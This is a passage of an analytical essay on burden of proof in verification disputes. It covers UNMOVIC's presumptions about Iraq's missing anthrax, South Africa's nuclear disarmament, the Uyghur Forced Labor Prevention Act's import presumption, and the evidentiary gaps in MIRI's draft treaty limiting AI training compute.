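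2. Iraq probably moved its anthrax out of Al Hakam before the war, because it had ordered its weapons plants to evacuate dangerous materials by 15 January. Information that UNMOVIC did not publish suggested that about 10,000 litres were in storage elsewhere. This fits the 3,400 litres left over by Iraq's account plus the extra 7,000.
3. Iraq probably did not bring the anthrax back to Al Hakam to destroy it that July. Staff were removing traces of the programme from the plant and had reason to expect inspectors at any time.
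4. UNMOVIC therefore stated a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres were "not destroyed and may still exist".

Evidence supports the first three steps, although outsiders could not check the unpublished part. The fourth does not follow from them, because even if Iraq did not destroy the anthrax at Al Hakam in July or August, it could have destroyed it somewhere else or at another time. UNMOVIC recognised this possibility and asked Iraq for proof of any later destruction. Without that proof, it presumed that the anthrax had survived.

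The anthrax had probably been gone for more than eleven years. After the invasion, Rihab Taha, who had run Al Hakam, gave American interrogators a different account, according to The Washington Times (2005). She said staff moved anthrax in April 1991 to a bungalow near the presidential palace at Radwaniyah, west of Baghdad. Later that year they deactivated it with chemicals and dumped it on land surrounded by barracks of the Special Republican Guard.

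Taha's team had not told the UN about this. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the invasion, reported that the main reason given was the staff's fear that the regime would learn they had dumped anthrax within sight of the palace. The group's account of the anthrax is also incomplete. One Iraqi source said that an assistant of Taha's had told UN inspectors in 1997 about dumping tanks of it in the desert north of Baghdad.

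UNMOVIC was right that Iraq's account was false, but probably wrong to presume that the anthrax had survived. Drawing an adverse inference from the missing evidence was misleading because the truth would have helped Iraq, but the people who knew it were too afraid of their own government to reveal it.

Some of the missing material would also have been harmless by 2003. UNSCOM could not account for 39 tonnes of an ingredient for nerve agents, but UNMOVIC expected it to be unusable after 12 years. Any botulinum toxin left from 1991 would have lost its potency. Anthrax was more worrying because spores in liquid can survive for many years if stored properly. A list of "unaccounted for" quantities does not show which materials would still be dangerous unless someone also assesses their likely condition.

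### The years without inspectors and the declaration of December 2002

Inspections stopped in December 1998 and resumed on 27 November 2002. Iraq said it had done nothing forbidden in the meantime. UNMOVIC had no known stocks or factories from this period to start from, so it had to verify an absence. It concluded that "the onus is clearly on Iraq" to provide information or find other ways to create confidence. The four-year gap mattered because Iraq had needed only two years to build Al Hakam and fill its tanks.

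Foreign governments reported that Iraq was making germ weapons in trucks and underground plants. These claims were almost impossible to disprove. Finding no trucks would not disprove the first claim, because Iraq could have dismantled them and reused the parts. Ground-penetrating radar revealed no underground plants, but UNMOVIC noted that its teams could have missed a hidden entrance. It asked Iraq for the employment records of former weapons scientists, the names of foreign suppliers and help setting up traffic checkpoints, but conceded that even this might not bring full certainty.

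The accusers provided little help. Ifft recalls that the United States promised UNMOVIC incriminating information but failed to deliver it, either because it released only part of what it had or because the information did not exist.

On 7 December 2002, Iraq submitted the declaration required by Resolution 1441. Twelve days later, the heads of both inspectorates, Hans Blix of UNMOVIC and Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA, reported that it was inadequate (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Blix was disappointed that it contained no new documents. If Iraq had no weapons, it could not have declared any, but it could have tried harder to explain what had happened in 1991.

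On 14 February 2003 Blix told the Council that Iraqi documents left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. He warned, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," but he did not exclude the possibility, and he insisted that it was Iraq's task to provide the evidence.

In his 7 March speech, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7*, Blix said that Iraq's initiatives had accelerated since the end of January. Iraq was digging up a site where it had destroyed bombs and had found eight complete ones. It had also named many people who took part in the 1991 destruction. Blix inferred that if Iraq still knew who had been there, it must also have records of the quantities. This was a reasonable ground for further questions but weak evidence that records existed, because an official can remember his colleagues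 without remembering how many litres they poured away. Interviews might have helped, but only 10 of the 38 people UNMOVIC had asked for a private interview had accepted its terms.

The inspectors made faster progress when they had an object to examine. Iraq insisted that its Al Samoud 2 missile was legal, but it had flown up to 183 kilometres in tests, and an expert panel concluded that it exceeded the permitted range. Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March and had destroyed 34 by the time Blix spoke. In the same meeting, ElBaradei reported on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, supposedly for enriching uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets and supplied design documents, procurement records, minutes of meetings and samples. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for uranium enrichment. Iraq could support its account of the tubes with records from a real project,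 whereas for the anthrax it had to prove what it had poured into the ground twelve years earlier.

### The American case for war

On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the case against Iraq to the Security Council. He warned of enough anthrax to fill "tens of thousands of teaspoons". Fox News reports that he said of the gap in Iraq's accounts, "This is evidence, not conjecture." The gap was evidence that Iraq's accounts were unreliable, but Powell's figure of 25,000 litres was the upper end of UNSCOM's estimate of what the missing growth medium could have produced. Iraq would have had a stockpile of that size only if it had made the maximum amount and kept all of it in good condition.

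The United States and Britain circulated a draft resolution stating that Iraq's declaration contained "false statements and omissions" and that Iraq had failed to cooperate fully, as quoted by CBS News. These two claims matched both parts of the definition in paragraph 4. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Council's members seemed to agree that Iraq had not cooperated fully, but not on whether to continue inspections or go to war. The sponsors withdrew the draft without a vote. Even a government that thought Iraq had failed to meet its burden of proof could reasonably oppose the war, because an unmet burden does not determine the penalty. Going to war because doubts remained would also stretch the precautionary argument well beyond the version that failed in *Pulp Mills*.

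The timing was also unfair to Iraq. A 1999 resolution required that Iraq's remaining tasks be "clearly defined and precise", which UNMOVIC understood as protection against accusers who kept raising their demands. UNMOVIC grouped about 100 open issues into 29 clusters and listed what Iraq could do to resolve each one. It finished this document on 6 March 2003 and offered it to Council members the next day. According to the Acronym Institute, a draft work programme based on it reached the Council on 19 March, one day before the invasion. Iraq had known most of the questions since 1999 but had almost no time to act on the new list.

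### What the Iraq Survey Group could and could not establish

The Iraq Survey Group had access that no inspectorate had ever had, because the United States controlled the country and had many of the weapons scientists in custody. In October 2004 the group's head, Charles Duelfer, told a Senate committee that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war (Arms Control Association, *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*). He also found no active chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programmes at the time of the invasion (RFE/RL, *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded*, 2004). Searchers had found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions.

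The group concluded that Saddam Hussein intended to rebuild Iraq's ability to make such weapons once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran. That intention was a good reason for long-term monitoring, but Powell had described an existing stockpile.

Even the Iraq Survey Group could not fully reconstruct the events of 1991. Its account of the destruction of chemical and biological agents relied heavily on Mahmud Firaj Bilal, the scientist who had supervised the work on the chemical munitions, and the group called this a weakness in its analysis. Other sources and earlier UN findings supported parts of his story, but the group could not physically verify it. It is hard to see how Iraq could have proved in its declaration what investigators who controlled the whole country could not prove.

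The finding is credible partly because it embarrassed the government that had paid for it. However, UNMOVIC (2003) complained after the war that it could not properly assess the group's interim findings because it had received only a public statement of them, not the report itself.

### Did the presumption fail, or did governments stop waiting?

Some critics conclude that the presumption failed because it treated missing records as hidden weapons. The anthrax calculation supports this view. Iraq's failure to prove that it had destroyed its anthrax became a reason to believe that 10,000 litres might exist. Searching more buildings and finding them empty would not have removed that doubt or met Iraq's burden of proof.

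Others argue that the system was working until the United States and Britain abandoned it. Iraq had admitted inspectors, granted access with few difficulties and begun destroying its illegal missiles. By then, the Arms Control Association reports, inspectors had found no concrete evidence that Iraq had revived its banned programmes. Blix estimated that resolving the key remaining tasks would "not take years, nor weeks, but months". He thought that strong outside pressure might explain the improved access, so the threat of force probably helped. Koch and colleagues, who generally favour firm enforcement, also regard military threats as effective against governments like Iraq's, but they concede that the invasion settled whether Iraq was complying at an "enormous" price.

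The second reading describes the last four months better, but a few more months would probably have achieved less than it implies. The lost records would still have been missing, and Taha's staff would still have had reason to fear the regime. However, more searches that found nothing could have made a large stockpile or an active factory steadily less likely. UNMOVIC had also suggested that where Iraq could not resolve an issue satisfactorily, stronger permanent monitoring might "provide compensation and confidence". The Council could then have responded to the missing evidence without deciding that the weapons existed.

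Iraq's record of deception made the presumption a fair reason to keep inspecting, but a poor one for an invasion, which required much stronger evidence that the weapons were still there. Neither resolution set a higher standard of proof for an invasion than for continued inspections.

### Why South Africa was believed

South Africa also disarmed in secret. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme only in March 1993, after officials had shredded many of the weapons documents. Yet the IAEA accepted his account within months.

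South Africa still had the highly enriched uranium from its bombs and years of operating records from the plant that produced it. Inspectors could measure the uranium and compare it with the amount the plant should have made. The amounts did not match at first, but after examining the records and interviewing staff, the IAEA judged the declared amount consistent with the plant's production. It found no sign that South Africa had kept back any weapons or material. South Africa also let inspectors visit former weapons sites and watch workers make its nuclear test shafts unusable.

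In January 2003 Blix, who had led the IAEA during those inspections, told the Security Council that South Africa had decided to disarm and welcomed inspection, while Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. This difference mattered because South African officials volunteered explanations that Iraqi officials gave only under pressure. De Klerk's government also wanted to end South Africa's isolation and had a clear interest in being believed.

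South Africa's willingness to cooperate would not have been enough on its own. Inspectors could still weigh the enriched uranium it had made, and a country cannot grow more uranium from a small sample. Iraq, by contrast, had already poured away its anthrax, which can be regrown in a tank. If South Africa had dumped its uranium in the desert and lost the plant's records, even the most cooperative officials would have struggled to prove how much there had been.

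## Goods from Xinjiang: a legal presumption where audits are impossible

The US Congress explicitly put the burden of proof on importers in the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021, as the UN Security Council had done to Iraq without using the term. The Act is a US statute, not a treaty, but it reverses the burden of proof for a place where independent checks have failed. It presumes that all goods from Xinjiang, a region in northwest China, were made with forced labour, and bars them from the United States unless the importer proves otherwise. An importer can avoid the presumption by showing that its goods came from somewhere else, but rebutting it for goods that did come from Xinjiang is almost impossible.

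### Why the auditors left

Millions of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. According to The Straits Times' *US bans imports from 3 Chinese genomics companies*, the United States and human rights groups accuse the Chinese authorities of interning members of these minorities and forcing them to work. China denies this. Western brands used to pay outside firms to inspect suppliers in the region.

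These inspections could miss a great deal. *A Letter regarding Xinjiang from Adrian Zenz and Scott Nova* (2020) describes an audit that found no forced labour at the supplier Huafu. But Huafu's training manager had told Chinese media that the government was sending workers to the company, and a local propaganda bureau had reported that the authorities trained Uyghurs before sending them there. Neither source had any reason to help foreign critics, so their statements are strong evidence that the state supplied the workers, though they do not show whether the workers could have refused.

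Auditors would have to interview workers, who may not dare to answer truthfully under police surveillance. In September 2020 five organisations said they would no longer audit in Xinjiang: Bureau Veritas of France, TÜV SÜD of Germany, RINA of Italy, and Sumerra and Worldwide Responsible Accredited Production of the United States. Three of them had previously carried out or commissioned audits there, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China*. The Trusted Professional reported that the heavy police presence made independent inspection nearly impossible. The Better Cotton Initiative, which promotes responsibly grown cotton, left a month later and called Xinjiang "an increasingly untenable operating environment" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2020).

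Congress had also come to see audits as unreliable. The House of Representatives voted 406 to 3 for an early version of the Act that described audits in Xinjiang this way, according to WITA's *What Forced Labor in Xinjiang Means for Supply Chain Due Diligence*.

### What the Act presumes and what rebuts it

The United States has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930. Under the older rules, customs officers need a reasonable suspicion of forced labour to detain goods and probable cause to seize them. Since June 2022, the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act has let them rely on a presumption instead. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 117-78* (2021) sets out two alternative basic facts: the goods were made "wholly or in part" in Xinjiang, or their producer is on a government list of companies, known as the Entity List. If either is true, the law treats the goods as products of forced labour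 and bans their import. A shirt sewn in Vietnam falls under the Act if its cotton was grown in Xinjiang.

To obtain an exception, the importer must have followed the government's guidance on tracing supplies and answered all its questions completely. It must also prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that no forced labour went into the goods. The Act does not define this standard, but courts usually take it to mean "highly probable", according to Global ELR's *US House of Representatives Passes Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* (2021). The standard lies between a preponderance of the evidence and proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the importer's burden is heavier than it would be under Morgan's version of a presumption. Customs must also publish a report on each exception within 30 days, which Global ELR expected would make officials reluctant to grant any.

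The importer can instead argue that the Act does not apply because the goods have no connection to Xinjiang or a listed company. This route is easier, partly because the "clear and convincing" standard applies only to exceptions. The importer also has to prove that something happened, for instance that the cotton grew in Brazil, which invoices and shipping records can document. An exception requires proof that nobody in the supply chain was forced to work, in a region where auditors cannot interview anyone.

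### What happens to a detained shipment

Suppose an American shop imports $40,000 worth of cotton shirts from Vietnam. The yarn came from a mill in eastern China, and customs suspects that the mill used Xinjiang cotton. Under guidance issued in June 2026, customs detains the shirts and the shop has 30 days to respond (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, *New Compliance Tools*, 2026). The shop usually has to pay for storage in the meantime, and customs may demand a bond of three times the goods' value, here $120,000 (Mondaq, *CBP Just Rewrote The Forced Labor Rulebook*, 2026).

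The shop says the cotton is Brazilian and submits purchase orders, invoices, production records and transport documents for every stage from the farm to the finished shirt, all translated into English. Customs may also use isotopic testing, which compares the cotton's chemical make-up with that of cotton from known places, to check the claim and detect mixing. If the documents and tests support the shop's account, customs releases the shirts.

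If the mill refuses to say where it bought its cotton, the shop will probably lose, even though customs has never shown that any of the cotton came from Xinjiang. This is harsher than an ordinary presumption because customs can detain the goods on suspicion alone, and the importer must then disprove even the basic fact, that the cotton came from Xinjiang.

If customs instead determines that the cotton came from Xinjiang, it excludes the shirts, and the shop can export them, destroy them, or protest and submit evidence within 180 days. To win an exception, the shop would need convincing evidence about the working conditions of everyone who grew, processed and spun the cotton. If information is missing for even one supplier, customs treats the whole submission as insufficient. The shop's best option is probably to sell the shirts in another country.

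### What the customs figures show

Between the Act taking effect and the end of July 2026, customs denied entry to more than 24,300 shipments worth nearly $1 billion, according to Department of Homeland Security figures cited in Mondaq's *China Blacklists Six U.S. Supply Chain Tracing Providers* (2026). McAllister and colleagues report that customs detained 17,651 shipments between October 2024 and April 2026 and denied entry to 10,959 of them, or 62 percent.

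Older shipment figures are not comparable with current ones because U.S. Customs and Border Protection now counts each import transaction as a separate shipment (*Revamped Forced Labor Website and 2026 Update*, 2026). In January 2026, Miller's *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard* (2026) gave a total of just over 18,000 shipments reviewed since 2022, probably counted by the old method. The higher numbers published since then do not show that enforcement has increased.

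In the older series, the share of goods released fell sharply. It had averaged about half before 2025, according to Mondaq's *The Impacts Of Forced Labor Prevention On U.S. Trade Policy*. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) put it at about 6.5 percent of the roughly 7,325 shipments that customs stopped in fiscal year 2025. Officials may have become stricter, or they may have stopped different kinds of goods.

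No public total of exceptions seems to exist. Customs' statistics combine goods found to fall outside the Act with goods granted an exception, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. Many of the released goods may have had no link to Xinjiang and so never had to meet the "clear and convincing" standard for an exception. The number of releases therefore does not show that officials lack the resources to apply the standard consistently, although Mondaq suggests it may.

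A denial does not show that anyone was forced to work. The detained shipments that McAllister and colleagues counted were worth about $16,700 each on average. An importer with legal goods may prefer to give up a shipment of that value rather than trace every supplier. This mistaken denial would look the same in the statistics as a correct one.

It is also unclear how much trade has shifted to other routes. The government claimed in a fact sheet, *In Just Two Years, Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force* (2024), that demand for compliant supply chains had led to growth and diversification among trusted trading partners. It was judging its own programme, and a change of suppliers does not show that fewer people are forced to work. Xinjiang producers can sell to other countries or supply factories abroad that export to the United States. Customs stops many goods from Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand,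 but this partly reflects where officials choose to look. Independent studies that measure the rerouting appear to be lacking.

### Enforcement in 2026

In March 2026, The Wire China's *Has Trump Shelved The Uyghur Forced Labor Law?* reported that enforcement had appeared to slow before customs changed its counting method. Detentions had dropped in April and May 2025 but later recovered. McAllister and colleagues find enforcement in fiscal year 2026 generally in line with the year before.

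On 3 August the government added 43 companies to the Entity List, a 30 percent increase that brought the total to 187, according to HSToday's *DHS Adds Companies to the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List* (2026). Covington's *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape* (2026) notes that this was the largest expansion so far and the first since President Trump returned to office. On 28 October the government added three genomics companies: BGI Genomics, MGI Tech and Shenzhen BGI Technology.

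According to The Straits Times, the Department of Homeland Security accuses two of the genomics companies of genetic testing that helps the government recruit and transfer forced labourers, and MGI Tech of supplying the equipment. Even if true, these accusations do not make it likely that forced labourers built a sequencing machine in Shenzhen, more than 3,000 kilometres from Xinjiang. Yet the Act presumes forced labour in everything a listed company produces. For these companies, the list works more as a sanction for helping the Chinese authorities than as a rule about evidence. The Act also sets no standard of proof for listing a company. MGI Tech says it will challenge the decision (Ma, 2026, *3 Chinese genomics companies strongly oppose US blacklisting*).

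China's response has made the presumption harder to rebut. On 5 August its commerce ministry barred people and organisations in China from cooperating with six American entities, including firms that tag cotton with DNA, test isotopes, map supply chains and audit working conditions. The order does not define cooperation, so suppliers may refuse to work with other tracing firms too.

A Chinese mill that withholds its records may now simply be obeying its government, so its refusal is poor evidence of forced labour. A judge deciding whether to draw an adverse inference could take this into account. Under the Act, the reason for withholding them makes no difference, because the importer bears the burden of proof and loses if the records are missing. A supplier's refusal is no defence, according to Mondaq.

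### Is it a presumption or a ban?

Allen & Overy's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Increases Pressure on U.S. Businesses* (2022) predicted that the presumption "may effectively amount to a complete import ban" because of the restrictions on auditing. The prediction is probably right for goods that really come from Xinjiang. By the North Dakota Courts' reasoning about conclusive presumptions, Congress came close to replacing a ban on importing the products of forced labour with a ban on importing the products of a region.

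Supporters can answer that a near-ban is justified. Zenz and Nova describe a widespread government policy of transferring workers to private companies after mandatory training, so the presumed fact is often likely to be true. The Chinese government also controls access to the evidence. The Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region's *43 Companies Added to UFLPA Entity List* (2026) calls the list one of the most effective tools for keeping such goods off the American market. But a Xinjiang farm that employs only willing workers has no practical way to prove it. The Act lets the importer, but not the farm, apply for an exception, and few importers would pay to defend a supplier they can replace.

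The burden is also heavier for small firms. A large company can pay for tracing software and lawyers, while a small one may not know who supplies its supplier's supplier. But Customs publishes 89-page guidance that lists recommended documents for each high-priority sector, so importers can collect them before they buy. This helps a small firm choose suppliers with good records, though it doesn't make an unwilling supplier cooperate. Russia never received a comparable list for the 9M729, and Iraq got its list of unresolved issues only days before the invasion.

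China's commerce ministry says there is no forced labour in the country, and its foreign ministry accuses the United States of using a false pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Ma, 2026, *China opposes US blacklisting of three Chinese firms*). The United States accuses China, competes with it in trade and judges every shipment, which is a good reason to want outside checks on the Entity List. The evidence about Huafu, however, came from Chinese sources. China could answer the charge by letting auditors interview workers without police nearby, but its August order made independent checks harder.

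Congress could accept such a harsh rule partly because importers have an alternative. A shop that cannot trace its cotton can buy from Brazil next time, and if customs wrongly rejects a shipment, the shop loses money. American officials have applied presumptions of denial to some exports of AI chips, and a chip maker denied a sale can likewise look for another customer. A state accused of a secret weapons programme has no such alternative, because the accusation concerns its own territory and it must rely on whatever records it has. If it fails to rebut a presumption, the other parties will go on treating it as a violator, and it may face sanctions or military action.

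## What draft AI agreements say about suspicion and proof

No treaty limits the training of AI models, so no government can yet accuse another of breaking one. The United States and China opened a new dialogue on AI in September 2026 but have not agreed on any limit. The rules discussed here come from a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. MIRI wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans, until someone can build it safely. The draft has two versions. One, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is a research paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

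Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, both versions rely heavily on inspectors. But inspectors can watch only the computers they know about, so the draft also needs rules for suspected secret sites.

### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the United States held the first session of their new AI dialogue in the United States as part of trade consultations, China's commerce ministry said on 24 September, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Within days, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical. The quoted passages provide for an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" but contain no limit on AI training and no procedure for handling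 accusations.

The channel seems to be meant for warnings about a government's own systems. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly if its own models are involved in a serious incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for alerting each other.

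Such a threshold could make responsibility easier to prove. Britain won the *Corfu Channel* case because Albania had failed to warn British ships about mines, although nobody could show who had laid them. A missing warning proves little while the United States and China have not agreed on which incidents each must report. If they did agree, one could hold the other responsible for failing to warn it without first establishing what had caused the incident.

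Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this promise, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

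UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. No published account of that session seems to be available, so it is unclear whether it took place. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the subjects Bessent had announced on 10 November included methods of testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of the technology. Neither subject would require the governments to judge an accusation.

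### The two limits on training

MIRI's limits apply to the total computation in a training run, measured in FLOP. Both versions ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and leave runs below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted. Anyone planning a run between these limits must first report it to an international agency, which can refuse it. The website version also bans further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP, and it counts all training of models that predate the treaty as further training.

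The ban would cover much of what companies already do. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both would have been illegal. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

The If Anyone Builds It draft also says that any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, must be in a declared facility that the agency monitors. The draft rates one H100 at 990 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 per second. At that speed they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, and real training is slower than this theoretical maximum. A violator who wanted to reach 10^24 sooner would need a larger group of chips, and hiding that group would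 itself be a breach.

For a run between the limits, the state that wants to train has a burden of production. It must submit the training code and an estimate of the computation, and give the agency supervised access to the data. The agency can refuse the run for insufficient access alone. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the run is approved, although the agency can extend the deadline any number of times.

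### A presumption about purpose

Under Article II of the website version, AI development that the agency has not authorised and that violates the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption covers only the purpose of the development, so the accuser must still show that a training run took place, that it exceeded a limit and that the agency had not authorised it.

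Suppose A discovers an undeclared data centre in B with the computing power of 5,000 H100s. B has broken the duty to declare its chips, but the Article II presumption does not apply, because it depends on the training limits and B may have used the chips to run existing models. If A can prove that B trained a model there with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, B can no longer defend itself by saying the model was for weather forecasts.

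This is a sensible use of a presumption, because purpose is often the hardest thing to prove. Under the ABM Treaty, the United States similarly did not have to prove that the Krasnoyarsk radar was part of a planned nationwide defence. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such presumption. In the AI draft, purpose matters because the clause on the use of force covers only activities "aimed at" developing or deploying superintelligence. Without the presumption, B could admit to the training run but deny that it was aimed at superintelligence.

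The presumption is in effect conclusive, because the text provides no way to rebut it. A company that trained a large medical model without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence, whatever its intent. That is harsh, but the company had a legal alternative, because the treaty's Executive Council can authorise exceptions by a two-thirds vote. The draft names medical technology and self-driving vehicles as possible subjects for exceptions.

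It is less clear what happens if a state trains a new model with 10^23 FLOP and does not report it. The state has broken its duty to report, but the run is below the threshold for the ban, so it may not be "in violation of the limits". The drafters should settle this, since the presumption can help justify an attack.

### When nobody can tell what the chips are doing

The If Anyone Builds It draft puts the burden of proof on the owner of the chips at declared facilities. The owner must switch off the hardware if the agency decides that its methods cannot give "sufficient assurance" (the draft does not define "sufficient") that the hardware is not doing banned work. Inspectors or other approved methods must then confirm that it stays off.

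Inconclusive evidence counts against the owner, but nobody has to find that it cheated. UNMOVIC similarly suggested that stronger permanent monitoring could compensate for questions Iraq was unable to answer. Idle chips are expensive, so the rule could still harm a compliant owner considerably. It also cannot stop a secret training run, because the agency cannot order a state to switch off chips it does not know about.

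Another rule addresses the problem Iraq created for itself in 1991 by destroying weapons without witnesses. States may destroy AI chips only under the agency's supervision, and broken or surplus chips count as working ones until the agency certifies their destruction. A state therefore knows what proof it will need before it destroys a chip. But the rule does not help with stolen chips or chips that a company has lost track of. If a state cannot find 500 of its registered chips, the agency has no destruction to certify, and the draft contains no other way to resolve the case.

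The draft also uses "presumption" in a different sense for sales. Sales of AI chips between member states have a "presumption of approval", although the agency tracks the chips, and sales to non-members have a "presumption of denial". Sales of chip-making equipment between members have no presumption of approval, and the decision depends on the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the treaty.

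These presumptions set the default answer to an application and do not require anyone to take a fact as true. The draft does not specify what would overcome a presumption of denial. Article I even seems to rule out exceptions for some chips, because it bars non-members from owning any chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

Current American restrictions on chip sales to China do not depend on any finding that China has broken an agreement. In November 2026 Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was the most advanced that China could buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. A government that controls the supply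 can refuse a sale on suspicion alone, but it needs better evidence to accuse another state of training a banned model on chips it already has.

### From a question to an attack

The If Anyone Builds It draft allows four responses to a suspected violation:

| Response | What the text requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | A "concern" | Any member state |
| Challenge inspection | "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities | A majority of the Executive Council |
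| Extra monitoring, surrender of hardware or a call for sanctions | A finding that a violation occurred | A majority of the Executive Council |
| Sabotage, seizure of chips or military action | "Credible evidence" of activities aimed at superintelligence | Any member state |

The accused state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. This is a burden of production with a much shorter deadline than states have met in practice. In December 1996, Cuba asked about the American aircraft and did not get an answer until February.

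The accuser does not have to provide evidence at this stage, and its concern may be only that a situation is ambiguous. A hostile government could therefore send a new question every day, as Russia could have done about the 46 facilities in Ukraine. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the draft creates a body that could judge the answers. If the matter remains unresolved, the accuser can ask the Executive Council to help adjudicate it.

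The draft does not specify what the Council should infer from silence or a poor answer. Missing the deadline would itself violate the treaty, and the accuser could easily prove it was missed. But once the Council finds any violation, it can do anything from issuing a reprimand to recommending force, and the text does not reserve the most severe responses for the worst violations. A late reply should at most lead to an inspection.

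Article II defines 16 terms, including "AI chips" and "H100-equivalent", but not "credible". No article assigns the burden of proof or sets a standard of proof for finding a violation. The drafters leave many details to annexes, but their notes on them do not mention evidence. They describe the text as an illustration and admit that they are "not well-versed in international law".

In ordinary language, information is credible if there is good reason to take it seriously. That standard can be much lower than a preponderance of the evidence. A former employee's statement may be credible even though an innocent explanation is still more likely. The two clauses therefore give the accuser a burden of production, but it is unclear how much more the accuser has to show.

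A low threshold makes sense for inspections, because they produce new evidence and a mistaken one does limited harm. To improve the information that reaches the agency, the draft also lets whistleblowers report anonymously and requires member states to offer them and their families asylum or humanitarian protection. Such protection might have helped in Iraq, where scientists hid the truth about the anthrax because they feared their own government. But an anonymous report is harder for the accused to challenge, which is another reason to use it to justify an inspection and not an attack.

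"Credible" is far too weak a standard for military action. "Evidence" arguably means more than "information", and the clause also requires force to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. States should normally try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first. But they can skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and the state that wants to attack decides whether it faces one. Tucker, who studied the yellow rain affair, wanted something close to the criminal standard of proof before other states even imposed sanctions.

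The drafters' low threshold is consistent with their warning in the preamble that superintelligence would lead to the deaths of all people. If that is certain, a missed violation is worse than almost any false accusation. But Scher and colleagues attribute a lower estimate, around 10 percent, to many experts, and they also address governments that accept it. Such a government would have to weigh the harm of a missed violation against that of a false accusation more carefully. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres over a false accusation could start a war that kills a great many people without preventing any violation.

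An attacking state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but it does not have to publish its evidence. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards and can respond if it was not "necessary, proportionate, or properly targeted". Poor evidence is not a listed ground for responding, although the Council could reason that an attack based on a false accusation was unnecessary. By then the damage would be done, as it was after the United States bombed the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan.

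The draft has a better rule for declared training runs. If the agency concludes that a declared run violated the treaty, it must give all members enough information to judge for themselves. A government that accuses another of a secret run has no such duty, although its evidence is more likely to come from intelligence that others cannot check. Other states might have to take the accuser's word, as with the Russian 9M729 missile. The draft could require the accuser to show its evidence to the Executive Council before any attack, except perhaps in a real emergency. The Council can already ask for closed technical sessions, so the accuser would not have to publish secrets.

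A member also gives up its right to retaliate against an attack that meets the draft's conditions. The attack must end when the agency certifies that the banned activities have ceased, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has abated. A falsely accused state would have trouble getting the certification, because it would have to show that it had stopped doing something it never did. Ifft's warning about certifying compliance applies here too. The accused state's quickest way to end the attack might be to give up legal hardware.

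### Who can block an inspection

In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the Executive Council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, and the other ten are elected. A majority of the Council can order a challenge inspection, and nobody has a veto, so eight members could send inspectors to China or the United States over that country's objection. The accused state must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime.

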